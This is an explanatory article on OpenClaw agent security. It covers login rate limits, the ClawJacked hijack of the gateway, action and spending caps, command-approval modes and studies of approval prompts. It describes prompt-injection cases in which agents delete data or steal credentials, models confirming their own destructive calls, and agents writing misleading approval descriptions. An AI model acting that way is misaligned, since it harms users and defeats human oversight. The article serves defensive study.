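OpenClaw sets separate limits for different parts of the gateway. The defaults for logins and administrative changes are:

| What the gateway counts | Limit | What happens next | Counted by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failed logins | 10 in 60 seconds | 5-minute lockout | IP address and credential type |
| Failed logins from web pages over loopback | 10 in 60 seconds | 5-minute lockout | Page origin |
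| Failed webhook logins | 20 in 60 seconds | 60-second lockout | IP address |
| Administrative writes | 30 in 60 seconds per method | Refusal until the limit allows more | Method, device and IP address |

A webhook is an address where another online service can send notifications. An administrative write is a request to change the gateway, for example by editing its configuration or installing a plugin. Each method, or kind of request, has its own allowance, so installing plugins does not use up the allowance for configuration changes.

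Only a wrong credential counts as a failed login. The gateway refuses a client that sends no token, but this doesn't use up any of the client's allowance. A successful login normally clears the count. Repeated lockout entries in the gateway's log mean that someone is guessing credentials. The gateway keeps its counts in memory, so replacing the gateway process clears them.

The gateway also limits each IP address to 128 open connections that have not yet authenticated, so that a single client cannot tie up unlimited resources. OpenClaw set the limit high enough for 100 people to connect at once from the same venue.

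### Choosing what to count by

Counting attempts by IP address is convenient because the server knows the address before the client proves who it is. But people behind one router usually share a public address, so one person's mistakes can lock out the others. An attacker with many machines can also make more attempts, since each address gets its own allowance.

Reverse proxies complicate this further because every client behind one appears to have the proxy's address, unless the gateway reads the client's address from a header that the proxy adds. Any client can forge such a header, so OpenClaw uses it only if the owner has listed the proxy as trusted. OpenClaw normally rejects traffic from an unlisted proxy on the same machine.

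The server must also recognise when differently written addresses are the same. OSV's *GHSA-5847-rm3g-23mw* (2026) reports that OpenClaw's webhook limit treated two notations for the same address as two clients, which raised the allowance from 20 guesses a minute to 40. Version 2026.2.22 fixed this by converting addresses to a standard form before counting.

Counting failed attempts separately for each credential type keeps one login method from interfering with another. Repeated bad device tokens do not lock out people who use the gateway's password, and a successful login with a device token does not erase earlier wrong guesses at the password. However, the server has to classify every attempt correctly. According to OSV's *CVE-2026-41333* (2026), versions before 2026.3.31 handled mixed credentials in a way that let attackers avoid the limit on password guesses.

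Counting failed attempts by page origin solves a problem specific to loopback, where all web pages in the user's browser reach the gateway from the same local address. If the gateway counted by address, a hostile page could deliberately fail ten times and lock the user out of the control page. With a separate count for each origin, the page locks out only itself. An attacker who controls several origins gets an allowance for each, but each page must also pass the origin check.

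OpenClaw's developers originally exempted loopback connections from the limit so that a local program with the wrong password could not lock out the user's command-line client. The exemption also covered connections from web pages, which made the ClawJacked attack possible.

### ClawJacked

Oasis Security's *OpenClaw Vulnerability* (February 26, 2026) describes the attack. A developer runs OpenClaw on a laptop, with a password-protected gateway that listens only on loopback. The developer then visits a website that an attacker runs or has compromised.

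A script on a web page opens a WebSocket to the gateway and guesses the password repeatedly. The gateway treats the connection as local, so it does not count, slow or log the failed guesses. In lab tests, Oasis Security's researchers sustained hundreds of guesses a second from an ordinary browser page.

Once a guess succeeds, the script registers itself as a new device, which the gateway approves automatically because the connection comes over loopback. The script then has administrator access, so it can read the configuration and logs, list the user's other connected devices, and give the agent instructions. Oasis Security's examples include searching the developer's Slack history for keys and running shell commands on a connected machine. The researchers tested the whole sequence from an unrelated website, and the user saw no sign of it.

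The attacker therefore did not need to manipulate the model. With an operator's access, the script could simply tell the agent what to do.

According to OSV's *GHSA-jmmg-jqc7-5qf4* (2026), OpenClaw users were at risk only if their gateway used a guessable password instead of a token. Oasis Security less precisely presents the flaw as a danger to any developer running OpenClaw. The OSV advisory calls it "serious, but conditional" and rates its severity 7.5 out of 10. A user with a weak password only had to open a malicious web page to be exposed to the attack.

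OpenClaw's maintainers released a fix within 24 hours of the report. It changed three things:

- The gateway extended its origin check to more of the direct connections that browsers make.
- Failed logins from web pages count towards the limit even if they arrive over loopback.
- The gateway no longer automatically approves a new device that connects from a web page, unless the page is the control page.

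The origin check is the most important of these defences because it blocks an unlisted site even if the site guesses the password. The limit on attempts helps when a hostile script runs on a page that passes the check, such as a page on a listed site that an attacker has broken into. If the script still finds the password, the change to device approval lets the owner refuse it.

The first fixed version is almost certainly 2026.2.25, which is the version given by Oasis Security, OSV and SecurityWeek's *OpenClaw Vulnerability Allowed Websites to Hijack AI Agents*. Techzine gives 2026.2.26, but the advisory and Oasis Security's account are more reliable.

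More seriously, Particle.news' *OpenClaw Patches ‘ClawJacked’ Takeover Flaw as Ecosystem Faces Ongoing Security Threats* labels ClawJacked CVE-2026-25253, which is the number of an earlier flaw that leaked the gateway's token. ClawJacked has its own entry in the US government's vulnerability database, NVD's *CVE-2026-32025 Detail*. A rate limit would not have helped against the earlier flaw, because the attacker received the token and had nothing to guess. GitLab's *CVE-2026-25253* (2026) dates from February 2, more than three weeks before Oasis Security's report.

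### Local programs after the repair

The repair kept the exemption for programs other than browsers. According to OpenClaw, the gateway still never locks out a program that connects directly over loopback. Instead, it counts the failures and delays its answers by increasing amounts, up to a maximum. OpenClaw acknowledges that this does not stop an attacker who can open many local connections in parallel.

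Local programs with the right credential also still get automatic device approval. An owner can switch this off, but setting up each device then takes an extra step.

VulnCheck's *OpenClaw 2026.2.25 < 2026.5.26 WebSocket Rate Limit Bypass* reports a separate flaw that let non-browser clients get around the limit on login attempts until version 2026.5.26. VulnCheck rates the flaw as medium and describes its main effect as wasted resources and reduced availability.

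### How long guessing takes

The time needed to try every possibility is the number of possibilities divided by the guessing rate. Oasis Security reported "hundreds" of guesses a second; the table below assumes 300. The last column assumes that the attacker makes 10 guesses, waits out a five-minute lockout and starts again.

| What the attacker tries | At 300 guesses a second | At 10 guesses per lockout |
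|---|---|---|
| 300 common passwords | 1 second | About 2.4 hours |
| A list of 1 million passwords | About 56 minutes | About 347 days |
| Every 32-byte random token | About 10⁶⁷ years | About 10⁷¹ years |

At 300 guesses per second, trying every password on the million-password list takes 3,333 seconds, or about 56 minutes. With a five-minute lockout after every ten guesses, the lockouts alone add up to about 347 days. If the password is equally likely to be anywhere on the list, the attacker needs half as long on average in each case.

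The figure of 347 days somewhat overstates the protection. An attacker who stays just below the limit, at nine guesses a minute, never triggers the lockout and could finish the list in about 77 days. A web page would have to stay open in the user's browser throughout, so the attack is still impractical for most websites.

A very common password is unsafe even with the limit. An attacker can make the first few guesses immediately and could try the 300 most common passwords if a user leaves a tab open for an afternoon.

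A token of 32 random bytes has 2²⁵⁶ possible values, so guessing it is hopeless even if an attacker can try a thousand times faster. OpenClaw's documentation suggests a token of this length, and its security audit warns if the token or password has fewer than 24 characters. A well-known phrase can pass that check and still be easy to guess.

The rate limit therefore matters most to owners who choose their own password. With a random token, it mainly saves computing resources and alerts the owner that someone is guessing. A random token also defeats guessing by local programs, which the gateway never locks out.

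### Limiting a manipulated agent

Limits on failed logins do not affect a manipulated agent, but a limit on its actions can. Suppose the agent must take a token from a bucket for each action. The bucket starts with at most *b* tokens and gains at most *rt* more in time *t*, so the agent can take at most

*b* + *rt*

actions in that time, whatever instructions the model follows.

Authensor, a company that sells security software for agents, uses token buckets in its SafeClaw product. Each type of action has its own bucket, so writing files does not use up the allowance for network requests. By default, shell commands have a burst of 5 and a rate of 15 a minute, which permits at most 5 + 15 × 60 = 905 commands in an hour. Network requests have a burst of 3 and a rate of 10 a minute, which permits at most 603 in an hour. Authensor says the limits are meant to give a person time to notice a problem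 and intervene.

If each command deletes one file, the agent can delete at most 905 files in the first hour. Without a limit, it might delete many thousands. But a single shell command can delete a whole folder, so limiting commands does not necessarily limit the damage. To cap deletions reliably, the program would have to count deleted files.

The bound is even less useful against theft. In the example of the summarised web page, stealing the credentials takes two actions, and any useful agent must be able to take two actions. Slowing down the agent's later requests does not recover credentials the attacker already has.

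A limit also helps little if nobody is watching. The user may see nothing until the agent replies, long after a slow series of harmful actions has finished. The agent needs to stop or send an alert when it reaches the limit, so that the user can use the extra time to intervene.

OpenClaw's cap on administrative writes is meant to restrain a faulty client or an agent stuck in a loop, and it protects only against such accidents. OpenClaw states that the cap is "not a security boundary", because anyone who makes such a request already has administrator access. An attacker can make up to 1,800 changes an hour with a single method and may need only one to weaken a policy.

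### Agents that cap actions or spending

OpenClaw's list of gateway limits contains no general cap on shell commands, file reads or messages. OpenClaw's *Tool-loop detection* describes a narrower control for repeated tool calls that make no progress. It is off by default, but when the owner switches it on, it warns after 10 repetitions and blocks the pattern after 20. A related check, on by default, stops an agent that keeps making the same call and getting the same result after OpenClaw has shortened an overlong conversation.

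These checks can save money when the model gets stuck, but they do not detect a harmful task that makes progress with every call, such as deleting 500 different files. Claude Code has a different kind of stop, based on repeated refusals, which "Sandboxes and model reviewers in place of prompts" covers.

Some other local agents have broader caps. OpenParallax's *Resource & Rate Limiting* describes a default limit of 30 actions a minute, intended partly to contain prompt injection. OpenParallax also allows at most 25 rounds of tool calls per message and lets owners cap approval requests per hour. Once that last cap is reached, it denies an action instead of asking, so an attacker cannot wear the user down with repeated requests.

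IronClaw, another personal assistant, lets its owner limit the number of actions per hour and the amount spent per day. Both are unlimited unless the owner sets them. The program limits each run of the model's working loop to 50 rounds of tool calls by default, but the count restarts with each run.

A strict default limit can interfere with ordinary use. ZeroClaw (2026) documented a limit of 20 actions an hour in February 2026. In *Feature Request*, a user who ran ZeroClaw for an internal team reported reaching the limit quickly during normal work and asked for a way to switch it off. Setting the value to zero blocked every action, so the user suggested a high value such as 10,000 as a workaround. ZeroClaw's *The security model*, a later overview of the program's main protections, does not list the hourly limit.

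The complaint shows why a single limit is hard to choose. Twenty actions an hour may be plenty for answering messages but too few for one programming task. That limit would also allow ten two-action thefts every hour. Separate limits on risky actions, such as sending data to a new server, would interfere less with ordinary work.

GitHub's *Rate Limiting Controls* addresses a similar problem for hosted agents by letting the owner of an automated workflow limit how many times each user can start it, for instance to five an hour. By default, people with permission to change the repository are exempt. The exemption is sensible for keeping strangers from running up a bill, but it means the limit won't apply if someone manipulates an agent working for a trusted user.

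The case for a cap is stronger for spending because the cap applies directly to the money the owner wants to protect. AWS lists running agents without budget limits as a common mistake. It recommends separate budgets for each cycle, task and day, and suggests slowing an agent as it approaches its budget instead of stopping it abruptly.

### Measurements of spending caps

An attacker can run up a user's bill without stealing anything. *Persistent Billable State* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) studies agents that use an outside tool whose answers an attacker controls. The attacker makes each answer long and encourages the agent to ask for more. The agent keeps the old answers in its conversation and sends them to the model again with every call, so the user pays for them each time.

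If the first prompt has *P* units of text, each answer adds *T* units and the agent makes *N* calls to the model, the total input is

*NP* + *N*(*N* − 1)*T*/2.

With *P* = 2,000 and *T* = 5,000, ten calls process 245,000 units and twenty calls process 990,000. Doubling the calls roughly quadruples the input, so a cap on calls alone controls the cost only inexactly.

In 243 test runs, the largest total input was 14,293 times the size of the first prompt. The most expensive attack session cost about $3.40 at list prices, compared with at most $0.025 for a harmless session. These sums are small, but an attacker could repeat the attack, and a longer session would cost more.

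Zhang and colleagues then added limits on the size of the prompt, its growth, the number of further calls and total spending. When they replayed 41 recorded attacks, the limits stopped all of them under each of three configurations. In a separate live test, the limits blocked all 10 attack sessions and allowed all 20 harmless tasks to finish. Those tasks had only four steps each, so the result does not show that the same settings would suit an assistant that works for hours.

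Few tools provide such limits themselves. In a random sample of 95 public repositories for MCP servers and their connection software, Zhang and colleagues found 17 with any of the four kinds of safeguard, and only one that limited cost. They argue that the agent's own software should enforce the limits, since it controls what goes back to the model.

Runaway spending also happens without an attacker. In *Token Budgets*, Khan (2026) collected 63 confirmed cases from public reports about 21 agent frameworks and related projects. A typical danger is a program that keeps retrying a failed request at a few cents a time. The collection cannot show how common the problem is, because Khan looked specifically for cases where it had occurred.

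Khan tested a spending cap that estimates the cost of each model call in advance and refuses any call that might exceed the remaining budget. In one comparison, all 30 runs without the cap went over budget, and none of the 30 runs with it did. A four-line counter using the same estimates worked equally well for a single agent.

Several agents sharing a budget are harder to control, because two of them can see the same remaining money and both spend it. A counter without protection against this exceeded the budget in all 30 tests, while one that made the agents take turns never exceeded it.

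Khan's default estimation method set aside about four to six times what calls actually cost, so it could refuse work that the user could afford. It also cannot guarantee the cap for reasoning models, because their providers charge for hidden text that the usual output limit does not control. For these models, Khan recommends relying first on the provider's controls.

Both studies measured spending, so their results do not show how well a cap would limit deletion or theft. *Trident* (2026) is more relevant to harmful actions because it caps the amount of information, measured in bits, instead of the number of actions. Its evaluation replayed recorded runs as if each had a 32-bit cap. With GPT-4.1 and no user reviewing requests, the share of attacks that succeeded fell from 4.1% to 3.1%, while the share of tasks completed under attack fell from 54.2% to 49.0%. With other models, the same cap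 reduced task completion by 8 to 15 percentage points. These are estimates, because an agent that knew how many bits it had left might have planned differently. When a user reviewed the requests, no attack succeeded even without a cap.

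## How a shell command is approved

An approval prompt might stop a theft that takes only two actions, too few for a rate limit to block. The agent has to wait while a person looks at the command. In the example of the summarised web page, the user could refuse the command that uploads the credentials.

According to OpenClaw's *Policy as code*, the agents OpenClaw, Claude Code, Codex and Goose all enforce approvals in ordinary program code, outside the model. A hidden instruction can therefore change which command the agent proposes, but not how the program applies its rules to that command.

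### What a fresh installation does

A new OpenClaw installation runs shell commands without asking for approval. According to OpenClaw's *Exec approvals* reference page, `security` is `full` by default, so a command does not have to be on the allowlist, and `ask` is `off`, so no prompt appears. A sample policy on the same page starts from `deny`, and a reader could easily mistake it for the default.

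OpenClaw's developers call this arrangement "YOLO mode". Their blog post *Safer Than YOLO* introduces an optional automatic reviewer without changing the default. They may later make the reviewer the default for more users if it proves useful.

An owner who wants approval prompts can apply a preset called "cautious". OpenClaw then checks each command against the allowlist, prompts for approval of any command that isn't on it, and refuses the command if nobody answers.

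### The five modes

Owners can also choose one of five modes directly.

| Mode | Command on the allowlist | Any other command |
|---|---|---|
| `deny` | Refused | Refused |
| `allowlist` | Runs | Refused without a prompt |
| `ask` | Runs | A person decides |
| `auto` | Runs | A model reviewer allows it, refuses it or asks a person |
| `full` | Runs | Runs |

OpenClaw's *Permission modes* suggests `allowlist` for an agent that needs only a known set of safe commands, and `ask` when a person should review each new command. It recommends `auto` for coding, where constant prompts would interrupt the work. "Sandboxes and model reviewers in place of prompts" covers the reviewer that `auto` uses.

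None of the five modes prompts for approval of commands already on the allowlist. An owner who wants a prompt for every command can get one with an older pair of settings. Under those settings, a saved "always allow" decision has no effect.

### From proposal to execution

With `ask` switched on, a command goes through these steps:

1. The model proposes the command in a tool call. It can also choose the working folder and set environment variables, which are named values that programs read when they start. OpenClaw rejects changes to the variable that tells the system where to look for programs.
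2. OpenClaw combines two policies, one from its own configuration and one stored on the machine that will run the command. The stricter of the two applies.
3. OpenClaw splits the command into its parts, finds the program that each part would start, and looks for those programs on the agent's allowlist. Each agent has its own list.
4. If every part matches, the command runs without a prompt. If any part does not, the gateway sends a request to the owner's connected apps, and the agent waits for the answer.
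5. A person allows the command once, allows it always, or denies it. Allowing it once covers only the exact command in the request, as "What the approval prompt shows" explains.
6. OpenClaw checks the current policy again just before it runs the command. If the owner has banned the command while the prompt was open, the approval no longer counts.

After a denial, the model receives the refusal as the result of its tool call. It can then try something else or tell the user that it could not finish.

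The two policies matter most when the command runs on a different machine from the gateway. For example, a gateway on a home server can send commands to the owner's laptop. If the server's configuration is set to `full` but the laptop's policy is `deny`, the laptop blocks the command. If the server is set to `ask` and the laptop is set to ask every time, the owner sees a prompt even for listed commands.

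Sessions on the gateway are an exception if the owner has given them full permissions. They ignore a stricter policy stored on the machine, so an owner who relies on that policy has to control who can start such a session. OpenClaw requires the "admin" scope to start one.

The model can request stricter approval prompting for a single command, but not looser prompting. Otherwise, a manipulated agent could turn off the prompt for a harmful command.

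### When nobody answers

If no app can show an approval request, or if the request times out, OpenClaw refuses the command by default. The owner can choose a looser fallback, such as running the command if it is on the allowlist.

Scheduled tasks often run when nobody is at the computer. OpenClaw sends their approval requests only to connected apps that can display them, never to chat channels, where the same request could appear every time the task ran. If no such app is connected, OpenClaw denies the request immediately and returns an error message with instructions for changing the policy.

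Refusing is the safe choice, but it can stop a nightly task at its first unlisted command. The owner then has to approve the command in advance or loosen the policy.

### What "allow always" stores

When a user chooses "always" for a shell command, OpenClaw saves the program, its exact arguments and the folder where the user approved it. If the user approves a search for "invoice" in one folder, the agent still has to ask before it searches for "receipt" there or for "invoice" in another folder.

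OpenClaw added the folder to these entries in version 2026.8.1. Older entries stopped working after the upgrade, so users had to approve those commands again. The folder matters because the same command can have very different effects in different places. For example, a command that deletes everything in the current folder may be routine in a temporary folder but disastrous in the user's documents.

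For a scheduled task, choosing "always" creates a permission that covers only that task and that exact command. It lasts until someone revokes it, unless the owner has set an expiry date. Any substantial change to the task cancels the permission, even if a later edit restores the original version.

Choosing "always" can have a much broader effect for tools on an MCP server. When Codex runs inside OpenClaw, that choice can cover one tool with any arguments. A person who chooses "always" when the agent asks to publish one harmless page may therefore let it publish other pages later without asking.

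Entries that owners write by hand are also broad by default, because an entry with only a program's name or location permits that program with any arguments. "How often users approve prompts in daily use" covers how many people write rules like this.

### Who can approve

OpenClaw's documentation states that approvals "reduce accidental execution risk" but are not "a per-user auth boundary". Because OpenClaw treats everyone who shares a gateway as trusted, approvals do not protect these users from one another. Approval also does not limit what a command can do once it starts.

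An agent that can control the mouse and keyboard might approve its own request. On a Mac, OpenClaw keeps its approval windows out of the agent's screenshots and blocks the agent's native mouse and keyboard input while a request is waiting. These protections do not cover browser automation or screen-control software from other companies. OpenClaw advises owners who do not trust the model against combining approval prompts with unrestricted screen control.

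### Four commands

Suppose the mode is `ask` and the owner has listed only `rg`, a program that searches files for text.

A search for the word "invoice" runs without a prompt. The entry matches only if the system finds `rg` in its usual places for programs, so a different file named `rg` in the project folder would not match. But the entry permits every search, and `rg` can read any file that the user can. A manipulated agent could therefore use it to read the credentials file from the earlier example without approval.

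The second command runs a search and then `rm`, which deletes files. OpenClaw requires every part of such a chain to match, so the unlisted `rm` means the whole chain needs approval. A search that passes its results to `wc`, which counts lines, would run without a prompt. OpenClaw's *Exec approvals* includes `wc` among six simple text filters that need no entry of their own, provided they only process text from another command and do not open files.

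The third command starts Python and gives it a short program to run, written within the command. Python is not on the list, so OpenClaw asks for approval. If the owner had listed Python without restricting its arguments, the command would run no matter what the program did. Listing an interpreter this way comes close to listing every command, since a Python program can read files, delete them or use the network.

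Owners who need Python have two ways to limit its use. They can restrict its entry to particular arguments, such as the name of one script. This fails if a second entry allows Python in general, and it does not prevent the agent from editing the script. They can also switch on a setting, off by default, that requires approval whenever OpenClaw recognises code inside a command. A person can then approve such a command but cannot save the approval for next time.

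The last command uploads a file with `curl`, a program for transferring data. Because `curl` is not on the list, the owner sees a prompt and can stop the theft. In `allowlist` mode, OpenClaw would block the command without a prompt, and in `full` mode, the default, it would upload the file. An owner who had listed `curl` to let the agent download web pages would also have permitted the upload, because the same program does both.

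### Why matching text is weak

An allowlist entry gives the name of a program and perhaps its arguments as text, but the shell's interpretation of that text determines what the command does. A shell is a small programming language that replaces some words with others, joins and splits them, and starts programs that may start further programs. OpenClaw has to predict the result. If its prediction differs from the shell's interpretation, an unlisted command may run.

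Suwansathit and colleagues counted 470 advisories filed against OpenClaw between January 31 and April 15, 2026, of which 77 (16.4%) concerned the part of the program that enforces command policy. Only the gateway's connections, with 121, and the adapters for messaging platforms, with 119, had more. In an earlier count of 190 advisories in February, command policy had the most, with 46.

OpenClaw's developers fixed three of these flaws in late February as separate bugs. Suwansathit and colleagues trace all three to a shared assumption that the text of a command is enough to establish what it will run. In each case, OpenClaw interpreted the text differently from the shell or the program being run.

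They argue that a longer list of forbidden forms would not solve this. They propose that OpenClaw interpret each command as the shell would and refuse anything it cannot interpret. Alternatively, OpenClaw could start listed programs directly, without a shell. That would remove the need to predict the shell's behaviour, but agents could no longer use chains and other shell features in commands that run without a prompt. OpenClaw would still need to understand the programs' own options.

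The current version already rejects some matches it cannot verify. For example, if it cannot split a command into its arguments, entries that restrict arguments do not match.

Many of the 77 advisories describe flaws that OpenClaw has since fixed, and their number partly reflects where researchers chose to look. A default installation has no allowlist, so an attacker does not need a flaw that bypasses one.

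Better interpretation of commands would also not solve the problem with `rg` and `curl`. Even if OpenClaw correctly identified that a command sends a file to a server, it could not determine whether the user wanted that.

OpenClaw also cannot check commands it does not run. Suwansathit and colleagues describe a malicious skill that got the agent to give its user false installation instructions. A user who followed them in a separate terminal would have run the attacker's program without any approval check.

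### Claude Code and Codex

Claude Code's manual mode asks before most actions that edit files, run commands or use the network. Sessions usually started in this mode in the past, but *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (Soldani, 2026) reports that interactive sessions have started in automatic mode on every plan since version 2.1.283. Users now have to choose manual mode unless their organisation or settings already select it. When nobody is present to answer, Claude Code refuses any call that needs approval, as OpenClaw does by default.

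Users can add rules that forbid an action, require an approval prompt or allow it, and Claude Code checks them in that order. A broad prohibition therefore overrides a narrower permission. Anthropic says prohibitions apply in every mode, including one that skips ordinary prompts.

Claude Code's rules also match text, but if a match is doubtful, the user gets an unnecessary prompt instead of an unexpected action. For example, if a command sets an environment variable before running a program, a rule that forbids the program still applies, but a rule that allows it applies only if the variable is one of a few that Anthropic considers safe.

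Approval in Codex depends more on what a command tries to access. According to OpenClaw, Codex's reviewed setting allows ordinary work in the project folder but requires a review for network access or for writing elsewhere. The sandbox enforces that boundary while the command runs, so Codex does not have to predict every effect from the command's text. This also reduces the number of prompts, although a command can still damage files inside the project folder.

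### A test of an added approval layer

Shan, Xin and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let the Claw Grip Your Hand*, built an extra approval layer for OpenClaw and tested it with six models. They wrote 47 harmful scenarios, including attempts to steal credentials, delete files and gain administrator access, and ran them with and without the layer. The defence rate is the share of scenarios that the model or the layer blocked.

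The layer lets known-safe commands through. It checks the rest for signs of danger by comparing them with a set of patterns (35 in the tests) and assessing each command's apparent purpose. It blocks the most dangerous commands outright. Under the strict policy that Shan and colleagues chose, commands of medium or high risk wait for a person to approve them.

| Model | Defence rate without the layer | Defence rate with the layer | Remaining attacks that the layer blocked |
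|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 83.0% | 91.5% | 4 of 8 |
| Qwen3 Max | 68.1% | 72.3% | 2 of 15 |
| GPT 5.3 Codex | 48.9% | 65.9% | 8 of 24 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 27.7% | 31.9% | 2 of 34 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23.4% | 25.5% | 1 of 36 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 17.0% | 19.1% | 1 of 39 |

The choice of model made far more difference than the layer. Across the six models, the layer stopped 18 of the 156 attacks that got past the model, or about 12%. The one-scenario gains for Gemini and DeepSeek could easily be chance, since a model may behave differently between runs. Newer versions have since replaced these models, so the individual rates are mainly of historical interest.

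Shan and colleagues report no human participants and leave tests with "actual human operators" to future work, so their results do not measure how well people judge approval requests. In their design, a request that nobody answers counts as a refusal. If a person approved some of the harmful commands that the layer flagged, the defence rates would be lower.

The layer's more serious weakness is that it missed so many attacks. It detects only attacks that match its patterns, and it checks each tool call separately, so it can miss a harmful task split into innocent-looking steps. In the three scenarios that asked the agent to reach files outside its working folder, the average defence rate was 17%.

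Only one of the 47 scenarios hid an instruction in a file that the user wanted summarised, the same kind of attack as in the web page example. Claude and Qwen refused the instruction with and without the layer, and GPT's behaviour varied. Kimi, Gemini and DeepSeek carried it out in both cases.

OpenClaw's own `ask` mode instead asks the user about every command that is not known to be acceptable. It would have prompted the user about an unlisted upload even if the command matched no known attack pattern. Shan and colleagues do not report testing this mode. It would probably catch more of their scenarios, but it would also interrupt the user much more often.

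### Tool servers and agent programs

OpenClaw's command approvals cover only shell commands, but an agent can also delete data or send messages through tools on an MCP server. The MCP specification says a person should always be able to deny a tool call, but it doesn't specify whether the server or the agent program must request approval.

Yao, Yang and colleagues (November 2026) examined the source code of both in *When Neither Side Confirms*. They drew 1,000 code repositories from the official MCP registry and looked for destructive tools, which can irreversibly delete or overwrite data, send messages, move money or run arbitrary commands. Language models classified the tools. Two people checked a sample of 60 and agreed with the models about the type of confirmation in 58 cases.

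An estimated 90% of destructive tools have no confirmation step on the server (95% confidence interval 82% to 95%). About 9% have one that the model can complete by itself, for example by setting a "confirm" argument to true. Fewer than 1% prompt a person for confirmation.

A server usually has to send a request for a person's approval through the agent program, and many programs cannot pass it on. Yao and colleagues found 168 tools that request approval by default before a destructive action. When the program cannot pass on the request, 30 of them carry out the action anyway, 100 accept confirmation from the model, and 38 block the action.

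In a sample of 41 popular open-source programs and developer kits, 16 of the 25 applications and all 16 developer kits have no approval step for ordinary MCP calls by default. Of the other nine applications, seven ask before ordinary calls. Codex uses the labels that a server attaches to its tools to decide whether to ask, and Qwen Code, a coding agent, uses a model. OpenClaw was not in the sample.

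Some tool server developers skip confirmation because they expect the agent program to ask for it. Developer kits leave the decision to whoever builds an application with them. When Yao and colleagues paired each destructive tool in their sample with each of the 25 applications, 60.7% of the pairs required no human approval for the call. Adding seven closed-source applications, including Claude Code and Kiro, lowered the figure to 47.5%. These percentages cover possible combinations under default settings and count a rarely used application as much as a popular one, so they do not show how often real users face the problem.

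Yao and colleagues also built a server with a tool for deleting notes and told an agent to list the notes and delete one of them. The list contained a planted instruction to delete another note. Four of five low-cost models followed that instruction in 479 of 960 runs, while the fifth never did. When the server had no confirmation step, all 180 attempts to delete the extra note succeeded.

Requiring a confirmation that the model could give itself helped only a little. The models set the "confirm" argument themselves and deleted the extra note in 127 of 169 attempts when the planted text did not mention the argument, and in 172 of 175 when it did.

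The most effective remedy would be for agent programs to ask the user about every tool that its server has not labelled as harmless. Yao and colleagues estimate that this would reduce the unapproved share for the 25 applications from 60.7% to 5.4%. Users would also see many more prompts. Among tools that looked destructive but turned out not to be, the share of pairs that require the user to answer a prompt would rise from 32.5% to 82.6%.

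Changes that depend on the servers would work less well. If every program could pass on a server's approval requests, 56.7% of the pairs would still have no approval, because most servers never send such requests. If destructive tools instead refused to run whenever they could not reach a person through the program, no call would run unapproved, but 71% of the pairs would end in a refusal. Some of those refusals would come after the user had already approved the call in the agent program, because the server cannot detect that approval.

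## What the approval prompt shows

An approval prompt protects the user only if they can tell what the action will do and the program then runs the action they approved. A manipulated agent might describe an upload of credentials as a routine backup, or get approval for a harmless script and change the script before it runs.

### Tying an approval to one command

Suppose the agent asks to run a script that tidies a folder. The user opens the script, finds nothing wrong and approves the command. If the agent edits the script while the prompt is open, the approved command will run different code even though its text is the same.

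OpenClaw guards against this by recording a command's details before it shows the prompt and checking them again before the command runs. For a command that will run on another machine, such as the owner's laptop, the gateway stores the exact command, folder and session. If the caller later changes any of these, OpenClaw discards the change and runs the stored version. As recently as June 2026, it rejected the run as a mismatch instead. It still rejects the run if the environment variables change.

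OpenClaw also records which program file each part of the command would start. If another program with the same name has since appeared in a folder that the system searches first, OpenClaw refuses to run the command. For a program file that someone could overwrite, it stores a hash, a short fingerprint computed from the file's contents. It takes a similar snapshot of the script in the example, so it would refuse to run the script after the agent's edit.

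An approval for one run cannot be reused. OpenClaw's *Exec approvals — advanced* gives a default wait of 30 minutes for an answer. Users who answer by typing a command in a chat app must include the ID of the pending request, so a general "approve" cannot run the wrong command.

### What OpenClaw cannot tie down

OpenClaw can tie an approval to at most one script file. Many scripts load other files, read settings or download something when they run, and any of these can change after the user approves. OpenClaw therefore describes its file check as "best-effort".

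If OpenClaw cannot identify exactly one file behind a command that runs a script, it refuses the command even if the user would approve it. This affects many shortcuts that software projects define for building or testing code. OpenClaw suggests running such commands in a sandbox or permitting them in advance. The refusal accurately reflects the limits of the check, but an owner who permits a command in advance will no longer see a prompt for it.

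When a command on another machine starts further programs through a shell, OpenClaw begins checking the identity of those programs only when the approved command reaches that machine. It therefore does not detect a program being replaced while the request is waiting for an answer.

Other agent software often links approval to action more weakly. Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill (2026), in *Approve What, Exactly?*, examined ten software packages for building or running agents and could measure this link for eight approval mechanisms. The link held in three and held only partly in one. In the other four, the action could be changed after approval. In two of those four, anyone able to resume the paused task could substitute different details, and a bare "approve" would then release the altered action. OpenClaw is not among the eight because Kodathala and colleagues only read its code and did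 not run it.

### Who writes the prompt

Ensuring that the agent runs only what the user approved offers little protection if the user approved the wrong action. In many designs, the agent describes its own request in the approval prompt, so a manipulated agent can leave out the harmful part.

Kodathala and colleagues give the example of a user who asks an agent to email a report to their boss. The agent prepares the email, adds a blind copy to an attacker's address, and describes the email accurately apart from the copy. The researchers showed this request to 15 language models acting as approvers. All 15 approved it when they saw the agent's description, but all 15 refused when trusted software wrote the prompt from the actual email and listed both recipients.

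Their design borrows from European rules for online payments, under which an approval code is valid only for the amount and the payee that the customer saw. It works as follows:

1. The agent sends its tool call to a separate server that it cannot control.
2. The server puts the call into a standard form, stores it and computes a fingerprint of it.
3. The server writes the prompt from the stored call and shows it on the user's phone. It lists every recipient, makes hidden characters visible and puts any explanation from the agent in a box marked as untrusted.
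4. If the user approves, the phone signs a message that includes the fingerprint.
5. The server runs the stored call once. If the agent sends different details, the server refuses them.

Kodathala and colleagues ran their tests with language models and simple programs that imitate an approver, some careful and some careless, and no people took part. The results therefore show what an approver could notice from a prompt, but not how often a person would notice it.

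One test used 609 pairs from AgentDojo, a public set of prompt-injection tests. Each pair combined a user's task with a planted instruction. The agent claimed to be doing the user's task while it requested the attacker's action, and a simulated approver compared each approval prompt with the task. Attacks succeeded 54% of the time when the agent wrote the prompt and 3% of the time when the server wrote it. The attacks in that 3% all used actions that the policy allowed without approval.

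By contrast, when a simulated approver believed the agent's explanation whenever one was visible, the attack rate was 54% with either prompt. Removing the explanation from the server's prompt reduced the rate to 5%. A designer who wants to include the agent's explanation should therefore at least keep it folded away, as this design does.

The second test gave the 15 language models 23 attacks and 11 harmless requests that looked somewhat suspicious. The models refused 30% of attacks when they read the agent's description and 98% when they read the server's prompt. Part of this gain comes from how Kodathala and colleagues designed the test. In several kinds of attack, the agent's description gave no sign of the harmful part, so no approver could have caught it.

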